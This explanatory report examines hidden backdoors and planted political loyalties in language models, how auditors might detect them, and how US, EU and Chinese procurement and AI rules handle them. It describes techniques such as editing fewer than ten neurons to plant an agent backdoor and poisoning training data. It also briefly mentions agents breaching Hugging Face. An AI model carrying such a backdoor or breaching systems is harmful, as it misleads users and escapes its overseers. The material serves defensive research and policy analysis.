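### Backdoors beyond any practical test

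Better tools may never find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the bank has no practical way to detect the backdoor.

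Their definition of undetectable compares how often a test flags the two kinds of model:

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) | ≤ ε(n)

This must hold for every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The number n sets the level of security, like the length of a password, and ε(n) shrinks towards zero faster than 1 divided by any power of n. In practice, the best available test does barely better than a coin toss.

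The guarantee depends on what the auditor can see.

| | Auditor can only query the model | Auditor also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network built on random features |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random networks are too hard to solve efficiently |
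| Result | No efficient search finds even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ | No efficient test distinguishes a backdoored model from a clean one |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. The result for auditors who can only query the model doesn't cover those who can read its weights. The stronger result does, but not for modern language models, which have many layers and are trained differently. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. So nobody has proved whether an auditor with the weights can find such a backdoor in a language model.

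The theorem also has little bearing on slants that ordinary users trigger. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense only if normal use almost never triggers it. Residents often ask about the sale of the port, so a slant on that subject can't meet this condition. The theorem is more relevant to a backdoor triggered by a secret string that somebody deliberately gives the model, for instance in a document it summarises.

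Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that poisoned data alone can't hide a trigger this well from someone with the weights. Suppose an attacker uses m examples, some with the trigger and some without, to teach a model to recognise the trigger. The training is then itself a method for learning the trigger from m examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a detector with

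error ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

where ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the attacker's model and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by mistake. If the trigger is too complicated for the defender to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

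This helps more after an incident than before one, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor with no suspected trigger lacks. If journalists had collected enough conversations in which a model pushed the Orchard Party, an auditor could use them to work out the trigger. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer or republisher writes directly into the weights.

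## What do training records and comparison with the original weights add?

Records help most when somebody altered a model after its developer had finished it. A buyer who can compare a download with the original doesn't have to guess which trigger or politician to test, because any undeclared change is suspicious whatever it does. Training data can also show an auditor which person or company the model favours, which questioning the model rarely reveals. But none of these checks can rule out a bias planted by the developer if the developer also keeps the records.

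| Record | What it can establish | Whom it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file is the one the signer released | Someone who altered the file afterwards |
| Original weights | Which weights changed, and by how much | A republisher or insider who altered a finished model |
| Training data | What the model learned from | An outsider or contractor who added poisoned texts |

### Is this the file the developer released?

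A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the hash of a download matches that of the developer's file, the buyer can be practically certain that the files are identical.

An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it, so developers can also sign the hash. The developer combines the hash with a secret key to make a signature, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key:

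signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the file)

Check(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

Without the secret key, the attacker can't make a valid signature for an altered file.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, recommend signing a fuller record that covers a model's origins, earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. They point to two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA, the latter originally a way to authenticate photographs and other media. Their employer, Microsoft, is working on its own signatures and automated weight analysis, according to a Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). Zeng and colleagues caution that a signature identifies the signer and reveals later changes but doesn't establish that the model is safe. Someone could also alter the file after delivery, so the buyer has to repeat the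 check.

Many people download a copy that somebody has fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed by storing the weights less precisely. The copy's hash won't match the original's whether the change was innocent or malicious, so users need to know what changed.

### Comparing the weights

If the original weights are available, a program can subtract them from the copy's. A useful measure for each neuron, a small unit of the network with its own list of weights, is

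r = |w_copy − w_original| / |w_original|

where w is the neuron's list of weights and the bars stand for the length of the list as a vector. In an identical copy, r is zero for every neuron. Ordinary fine-tuning makes r slightly larger than zero for a great many neurons. A few neurons with a large r among thousands that barely moved would suggest that somebody edited them directly.

The comparison is quick because two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 128 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a fast disk can read in about a minute. It also doesn't need the assumptions about the payload that Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner relies on.

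A harmful change to a model can be very small. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues published Lazarus, a technique that puts a backdoor into an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons. The model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the activation rate was 51.0% when they fitted the edit to 23 example sessions and 83.7% when they used about 2,400. The team measured what the models would write next in recorded sessions, so the rates could differ for agents acting freely.

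Ordinary tests would not have revealed the edits. On a set of 88 computer tasks, the unedited Qwen model completed 41 and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The edited versions also scored close to the original on a mathematics competition.

An edit this small suits a short, fixed output such as a command. A slant on the sale of the port has to affect answers to many different questions, so somebody would more likely plant it by fine-tuning, which leaves a different pattern in the weights.

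### Can an auditor manage without the original?

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. Each agent examined one model at a time for up to two hours, without the original for comparison or any hint about the trigger or payload.

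The team also built a simple classifier from five measurements of the weights, some of which came from studying how the agents had found the edits. They trained it on about two-thirds of the models and tested it on the remaining 35 edited and 31 clean models.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
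| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| Classifier | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

Where an agent's figures don't add up to 100%, the agent reached no decision on the remaining models. GPT-6 Astra never called a model clean, so it could only give a buyer warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 did call some models clean, but 47 of them had been edited.

Suppose again that a public site hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them have a backdoor of this kind. At these rates, the classifier would find about 91 of them but also flag about 9,700 clean models. GPT-6 Astra would find about 73 and flag about 970 clean models. The 970 figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean models.

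Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." He gave no figure for how much the comparison improves detection. But his reasoning is sound for edits that heavily alter a few neurons, because those neurons are easier to spot in a list of differences than among the natural oddities of a single model.

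ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objected that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The research paper does give rates, so that part of his objection applies only to the article. His point about cost is stronger, because if each audit took the full two hours, checking 100,000 models would take 200,000 hours of agent time.

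Kirkwood also said that a scanner that catches experimental edits might not catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the classifier only on the kind of edit they had studied. Their test models were also variants of the same three base models as the training models, which probably made the task easier. Microsoft hasn't seen any attacker use the technique, so nobody knows how well the detectors would work on a real case.

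### When the copy is supposed to be different

How much a comparison reveals depends on what the republisher claims to have done. If they claim to have changed nothing, any difference is evidence against them. If they claim only to have compressed the model, the buyer can compress the original in the same way and check that the results match.

A republisher's claim to have fine-tuned the model is much harder to check. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show large changes in a few places. But a secret loyalty planted by fine-tuning would probably also change the weights broadly. Comparing them with the original weights would confirm that the model was trained, as the republisher said, but wouldn't reveal what the training taught it.

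A more detailed comparison may help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared what makes each neuron respond, and how it affects the output, in a fine-tuned model and in the original. They report that this helps an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately put into models. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If that holds generally, a neuron's role in the original model could suggest a topic to ask about, which might be enough to shorten an otherwise hopeless search.

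Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification, sometimes in different countries. This makes it easier for one of the parties involved to add a backdoor and harder to hold anyone responsible. If each party keeps a signed copy of the model it received and the version it passed on, an auditor can compare successive versions and find the stage at which a suspicious change appeared. Without those copies, the auditor can only measure the total change from the original.

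The same method can detect a secret edit that an engineer at the original developer makes to the finished weights before release. The company can compare the released file with a signed copy of the last version its training run produced, as long as it kept one and the engineer couldn't replace it too.

### Screening the training data

Data screening can expose a planted behaviour before the model learns it. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the diluted datasets they had used to train a secret loyalty to a politician. These mixed poisoned conversations with innocent ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset for concern on a scale from 1 to 5, and checked how many of the highest-rated ones were poisoned.

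| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned conversations to expect in a sample of 100 | Highest-rated conversations | Poisoned among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These counts are tiny, but they support the claim that screening beats chance at the two higher levels. Seven conversations picked at random from the first dataset would include five or more poisoned ones about once in 2,000 tries. Three out of five in the second dataset would happen by chance about once in 450 tries. One out of three in the last dataset is much weaker evidence, because it would happen by chance about once in 11 tries. The true share of poisoned conversations among the top-rated ones there could plausibly be from 6% to 79%.

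Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, which doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor got worse. In every dataset, it gave its highest ratings to two innocent conversations, so its false-alarm rate stayed at about 2%. It also caught nine of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations expected across the three samples, or about 40%. At the same rates, a dataset of 100,000 conversations with 250 poisoned ones would produce about 100 correct flags and 2,000 false ones.

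A team could read 2,100 conversations and wouldn't need to find every poisoned one. From a single conversation that encourages violence on behalf of a named politician, the auditor would learn whom to ask the model about. In the black-box audits of the same loyalty, nobody got a full confession from the model without that name.

However, Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations were unusually easy to recognise because they encouraged extreme action. A reviewer would have more trouble spotting a polite, one-sided answer about the sale of the port. Some training data, such as the number lists in the distillation experiments, carries a trait that no reader can see.

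Reading a whole pretraining dataset is also much harder than reading a fine-tuning one. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the data. A random sample of 100 documents would have about a one-in-6,000 chance of including any of it, so the developer would have to check all the data. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, having a language model read all 260 billion tokens would cost $260,000, about six times the estimated cost of training the model on them.

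Developers can filter pretraining data with relatively little computing. Casper and colleagues describe a multi-stage filter that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. They report that filtering has worked best for removing whole fields of technical knowledge and less well for tendencies such as toxicity. A hidden slant is closer to a tendency, and the developer may not know which subject to filter for.

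### Fully open models

Most open-weight models come without their training data, so outsiders can't screen it. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often don't even report in a model's documentation how much data they filtered out.

OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues introduced it in *OLMo* (2024) and released the training data, the code and many intermediate versions of the weights along with the finished model. An auditor could search the data for every mention of a politician or test the intermediate versions to see when a slant first appeared. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Liu, Blanton and colleagues, describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between the model's answer and its training data within seconds. If OLMo began praising the Orchard Party in an odd phrase, the tool could show where the phrase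 came from.

A slant tied to a topic may have no such phrase, because the model could learn it from thousands of differently worded texts, none of which closely matches the answer. Published data can still be poisoned. The first OLMo models were trained on Dolma, the dataset that outsiders could poison through Wikipedia, according to the estimate that Souly and colleagues cite. But publishing the data does give many people the chance to notice the poison, including supporters of the party it harms.

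### Proving that a model came from the declared data

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it, or on nothing else. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that developers back up claims about their training data with evidence an outside verifier can test. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. It also has to commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient order afterwards.

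The verifier can then repeat part of the training by starting from one saved version, training on the declared data, and checking that the result matches the next saved version. Choi and colleagues also describe a test that takes less computation. A model briefly predicts text better just after training on it, so if a saved version shows no such improvement on the text it had supposedly just trained on, the transcript is probably false.

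A verifier could still miss a small number of undeclared training examples. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 intermediate versions of the model and trains on the undeclared examples in only one of the intervals between them. A verifier who repeats 20 randomly chosen intervals has a 2% chance of picking that one. If the developer spreads the examples over the whole run, every interval contains some, but they change the weights very little in each. The verifier might not detect such small changes, because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently. Even an honest repetition doesn't match exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies.

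In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got different types of GPU to produce identical results by recording how the original run rounded its numbers. The largest language model they tried was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments.

Another approach is a cryptographic proof that the training followed the declared steps, which a verifier can check without seeing the data or the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents such a system. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each update of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a training run of 143,000 updates, the length of Pythia's, would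 take about four years, and a language model is hundreds or thousands of times larger than that classifier.

### When the developer keeps the records

A developer can slant a model towards the Orchard Party and sign it, and the signature will be valid. Comparing a download with the original will show no differences, because the original is slanted too. The developer could publish an earlier version for comparison, but if the slant came from pretraining, that version may already contain it.

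Training records won't show poisoned examples that the developer leaves out. Verifiable training would make such omissions riskier, but even a complete and truthful record can fail to expose a bias. Graham and colleagues shifted a model's politics by training it on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics. A verifier would confirm that the record of that training was complete and accurate without noticing the slant, because nothing in it would look like a hidden bias.

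The checks become more useful once the developer no longer controls all the evidence. An outside body could hold a hash of the training data from before the run began, which would expose later deletions. Outsiders could also retrain a fully open model from its published data, which would cost about $42,000 for a model with 13 billion parameters, by the earlier estimate. The new weights would differ from the released ones anyway, because small differences accumulate over a long run, so the auditor would have to compare the two models' answers. If only the released model favoured the Orchard Party, its developer would have to explain the difference. If both did, the cause would probably be in the published data, and the auditor would still have to decide whether somebody had put it there on purpose.

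## What do neutrality rules require, and can compliance be checked?

US federal agencies may buy only language models developed to be truthful and politically neutral, and developers must not secretly build partisan judgments into them. An agency can check whether a supplier has handed over the right documents, and it can test the model's answers. Neither check shows what the developer intended or is likely to find a bias with a rare trigger. The European Union's AI Act addresses data poisoning in some systems but has no general duty of political neutrality, while China's rules require a particular political slant.

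### What the US order forbids

President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. The order covers purchases by federal agencies and doesn't apply to private buyers. It tells agencies to procure only models developed in accordance with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
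- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, except where the user asked for such judgments or can easily see them.

Because of the exception, whether a judgment breaches the ban depends largely on whether it is hidden. A developer that published a system prompt favouring free-market economics might be exempt, because users could see the judgment. A secret loyalty to the Orchard Party would be a clear breach. A hidden preference for a company's products is harder to classify, since advertising is not obviously partisan or ideological. False claims about the products, however, would violate the first principle.

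The order's examples are open biases, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which anyone could find by asking for a picture. For a hidden bias, an agency would have to establish that the outputs contain a partisan judgment, that the developer put it there on purpose, and that users couldn't readily see it. Testing the outputs can establish that they contain a partisan judgment but, as with the flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code, not that the developer intended it.

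| How the slant got into the model | Does the ban on intentional encoding apply? | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained it in and told users | Probably not | Published documents |
| The developer trained it in secretly | Yes | Training records, internal messages, a whistleblower |
| An outsider poisoned the web text | Not to a developer who didn't know | The poisoned texts and their source |
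| A republisher fine-tuned a copy | Only if the republisher counts as a developer | The original weights and the republisher's records |
| Lopsided training text produced it by accident | No | Training data, and signs that nobody chose it for that purpose |

The order doesn't define "developer", so the republisher's position is unclear. In most of the other rows, the organisation under suspicion holds the decisive evidence.

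### Compliance by disclosure

The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as system prompts and evaluations. Where practicable, OMB also had to avoid making vendors disclose weights. OMB published the resulting memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, so it was still in force in December 2026.

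Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about bias tests, including paired prompts on political topics. It may ask whether any training took place abroad, whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's regulations, and whether a vendor that didn't develop the model has fine-tuned it. These questions are relevant to hidden bias, but agencies don't have to ask them, and a vendor might lie or not know the answers.

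A footnote in the OMB memo exempts models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence, but the memo applies if the agency buys the same model as part of a paid product. OMB says agencies should still set up procedures to check exempt models before use, but it doesn't specify any tests. An agency that downloads free weights from a public site may have no vendor to question and no contract to enforce, even though this is when a republisher could most easily supply an altered copy.

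Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects to vendors evaluating themselves. She notes that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, but this one doesn't mention it. The memo also sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. For instance, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes its training data only as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. An agency couldn't use that description to look for poisoned examples.

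Hickok's organisation campaigns for stricter rules on government AI. Independent testing wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody guesses, but it would stop the vendor from choosing which tests to run and which results to report. Hickok also criticises arrangements that let complaints go only to the vendor. If users in ten agencies each reported one odd answer about the same politician, the vendor might be the only one able to connect the reports.

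### How the purchasing clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract terms. It published two drafts before issuing the final clause on 28 September.

| Version | Political bias | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Commercial efforts to keep the system neutral, and no intentional encoding of partisan judgments | Banned, including foreign components |
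| June draft | No partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other configuration | Contractors to make maximum use of American systems |
| Final clause | Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective | Maximum use of American systems, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied the order's language about intent. It also called for documentation of known biases, including commercial and personal interests, advertising and endorsements. That list would have covered a hidden preference for a company or a single politician more clearly than the order does, but only if the contractor knew about the preference.

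According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the June draft named the methods by which a bias might enter. This would have made training records more directly relevant. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected that the neutrality terms could cover choices of training data made in good faith. The objection is reasonable because every developer has to select data, and somebody can usually find a political effect in the selection. Intent is hard to prove, but a rule that doesn't require it can punish developers for accidental bias.

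The final clause drops the ban on encoded judgments. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions. An agency can look for evidence of effort, such as test results and records of how the contractor chose the model and responded to complaints. But a contractor could make all those efforts and still deliver a model with a backdoor that somebody else planted.

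The change in wording doesn't repeal the executive order. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman says the revisions reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually." The clause still lets the government request documents about the neutrality principles, though it no longer lists them.

GSA put the clause into effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It used a class deviation, which lets it depart from its normal regulations before completing formal rulemaking. The clause covers GSA contracts in which a language model is a material feature and takes in or outputs government data. It generally doesn't apply to a contractor's internal use of AI.

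### What the government can test

The final clause allows the government to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. These powers are more useful than a ban on intentional encoding because they let an agency act on a bad result without proving why the bias is there. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Officials with different political views could reach different verdicts on the same answers.

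In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its benchmarks secret. Secret questions are harder for a developer to prepare for, but an agency testing 10,000 varied prompts would still probably miss a bias that one request in 100,000 triggers. Secrecy also makes it harder for the supplier to challenge a mistaken result.

Contractors have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias. After due diligence, they must also disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor using another company's model may depend on that company for this information. If the company hides a change, the contractor may truthfully report finding none.

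Contract obligations may also fail to reach the developers of open-weight models. The June draft would have passed obligations down to these developers, a plan the trade group PSC (2026) called unworkable. A company can download an open-weight model without signing a contract with its developer. The final clause passes obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data, and a developer that only publishes its weights handles none. This rule suits data protection, because a contractor that runs the weights on its own computers controls the data. It works less well against hidden bias, because the developer is the party most able to plant a bias and may have no obligations under the contract.

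The penalties may also be small. After termination for cause, the clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25% of the affected order. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 each. For a new order at that price, the cap would be about ten cents, though losing future government business could cost a supplier far more.

### When a supplier controls the evidence

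An agency relying on a vendor's test results has to know that the results came from the model it is buying. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied a simple version of this problem in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,500 small classifiers and had an auditing program decide whether a reported answer was the classifier's real response to a query or its response to some other input. They varied the program's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the classifier's internals it could read.

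Access to a model's internals, especially its earliest layers, helped most in catching these substitutions. More queries and computing helped more than access in measuring the average difference in how a classifier treats two groups. That measurement resembles the paired test of neutrality, so an agency may be able to measure an ordinary slant without the model's weights, which the order tells officials to avoid demanding. Without the weights, the agency would have less protection against a vendor that faked its evidence.

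These classifiers had only five inputs and are a poor guide to secret loyalties in language models. Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one layer of internal activations was crucial, but deeper access added little and sometimes worsened detection of kinds of lie that the auditing program hadn't trained on. For an open-weight model, the agency can download the weights and run its own tests, so knowing what to ask is a bigger obstacle than access.

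### EU duties for open-weight models

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI on the European market, including through private sales. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

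A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The summary might help an auditor see which large sources a developer used, but it doesn't list every document, so it could easily omit 250 poisoned ones.

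The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect society at large. Their providers must also test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Consider a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, its training takes

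6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations,

or about a quarter of the threshold. Even a very large open-weight model can therefore escape the presumption.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also become its provider under the law. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. By the earlier estimate, planting a narrow secret loyalty takes far less computing, so a republisher could add one without taking on a provider's duties for general-purpose models.

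Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pretrained components, which the Act calls data poisoning and model poisoning. Because the duty concerns attacks on a system, it applies more clearly to text poisoned by an outsider than to a bias planted by the developer. It was not yet in force in December 2026, because the EU had postponed it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

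Systems intended to influence elections or voting count as high-risk, but the Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what its provider says about it. The provider of a general assistant that secretly favours the Orchard Party would not declare that purpose. Since February 2025, a separate ban has covered manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It might cover an extreme case, but it would be much harder to prove that a slightly one-sided briefing changed a vote and caused significant harm.

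Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, it could obtain evidence that a US agency would never get from a vendor's card. But it can use them only to check compliance with those duties or investigate systemic risks, and a small political slant in an ordinary open-weight model may be neither a breach nor a systemic risk.

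### State audits and the White House accord

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 concern independent audits of AI rather than neutrality. An audit requirement helps with hidden bias only if the auditor's task includes looking for it. An auditor checking whether a model will help with weapons, for example, might never ask it about a politician.

Reporting rules have the same limitation. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A hidden bias towards one candidate would probably not qualify.

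The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors. An outside auditor could look for secret loyalties, but the accord gives nobody a legal right to require this. A company that controls the terms of an audit can also limit what the auditor learns. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

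### China's required slant

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt technology that its developer doesn't offer there.

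Compliance with this kind of rule is easier to check than neutrality. A regulator already knows which subjects and answers it objects to, so it can ask the model about them directly. It also doesn't need to prove intent, because a forbidden answer breaks the rule even if it was accidental. However, a model that passes could still be loyal to someone else, such as the company's owner.

The same training can put a model in conflict with the American order. A developer may slant its weights to satisfy Chinese regulators and then publish them worldwide with the slant intact. The legal requirement is public, but an American user who gets a one-sided answer about Taiwan may not know that Chinese law is the reason. GSA's disclosure duty directly covers this situation if the contractor can find out what the developer did.

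### Should buyers exclude models by country?

GSA's March draft would have banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", which covers British and French models as well as Chinese ones. The June draft replaced the ban with an instruction to "maximize" the use of American systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the law firm Alston & Bird reports that GSA also asked the public whether the June draft dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models altered to affect their outputs covertly, which is close to a description of a backdoor.

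The best argument for restricting models by origin is that testing can't prove that a model has no hidden bias, so a buyer has to rely partly on who made it. Chinese developers are legally required to favour the official line, and tests have found such slants in their models, so origin affects the chance that somebody planted a bias. It also affects the chance of proving it. American courts can order an American developer to hand over training records and internal messages, which may be the only evidence of intent, but they have much less power over a company in China.

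The case against a ban is that a model's origin is a poor guide to what is in its weights. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model, wherever its developer is based, and an insider at an American company could plant a loyalty too. Many models also have no single country of origin. A rule based on the original developer's country would allow the heavily biased Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers but ban the Chinese model after Nous Research reported removing most of its propaganda.

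A ban also has drawbacks, because much AI software depends on freely available components from several countries. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to remove its foreign-based restrictions on open-source components, while ACT asked for a risk-based test. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote in the summer of 2026 that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop. That principle protects government data from a foreign host but doesn't address bias already in the weights. Nvidia and the trade groups' members have a commercial interest in looser rules.

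GSA's final clause distinguishes models by how open they are as well as by origin. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a fully open model as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all open to public inspection. Contractors don't have to pass requirements about foreign control down to the suppliers of such models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models released without their training code and data. The distinction is sensible because outsiders can search published data for poisoned examples, although the clause doesn't require anyone to do so.

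## What can providers, auditors and buyers do now?

Providers can control who can change their training data and weights. Auditors can state exactly what they tested and how small a bias they could have detected. Buyers can test a model in the setting where they will use it and limit the damage a bad answer can do. These measures work best against outsiders and republishers. A bias the developer planted is harder to deal with, because the developer usually decides what auditors may see.

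### How much access does an auditor need?

Arguments about auditing usually concern how much of a model's internals an auditor may see. Goyal and colleagues also measured when more queries or a larger auditing program can make up for limited access, in two experiments with small classifiers trained on synthetic data and one with language models.

For the gap between groups, the table gives the change in the average error of the auditor's estimate, so a larger fall is better. For the other tasks, it gives AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

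| Audit task | More queries | A larger auditing program | More access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a gap between two groups | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger programs | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 |
| Catching substituted answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting a language model's lies | AUROC rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 | The first layer adds 0.13 and each further layer 0.01 or less |

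The gap between groups depends only on the classifier's outputs, so access to its internals adds little when measuring it. If an auditor estimates the gap with a simple average, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cuts the typical error to a fifth.

In the substitution task, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made, because either answer could be genuine. With full access, the auditing program did better than guessing, but it still ranked a genuine answer as more suspicious than a faked one about three times in ten.

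The lie-detection task shows most clearly that access to activations can make up for having fewer examples. With one layer of activations, 100 examples gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 examples without activations.

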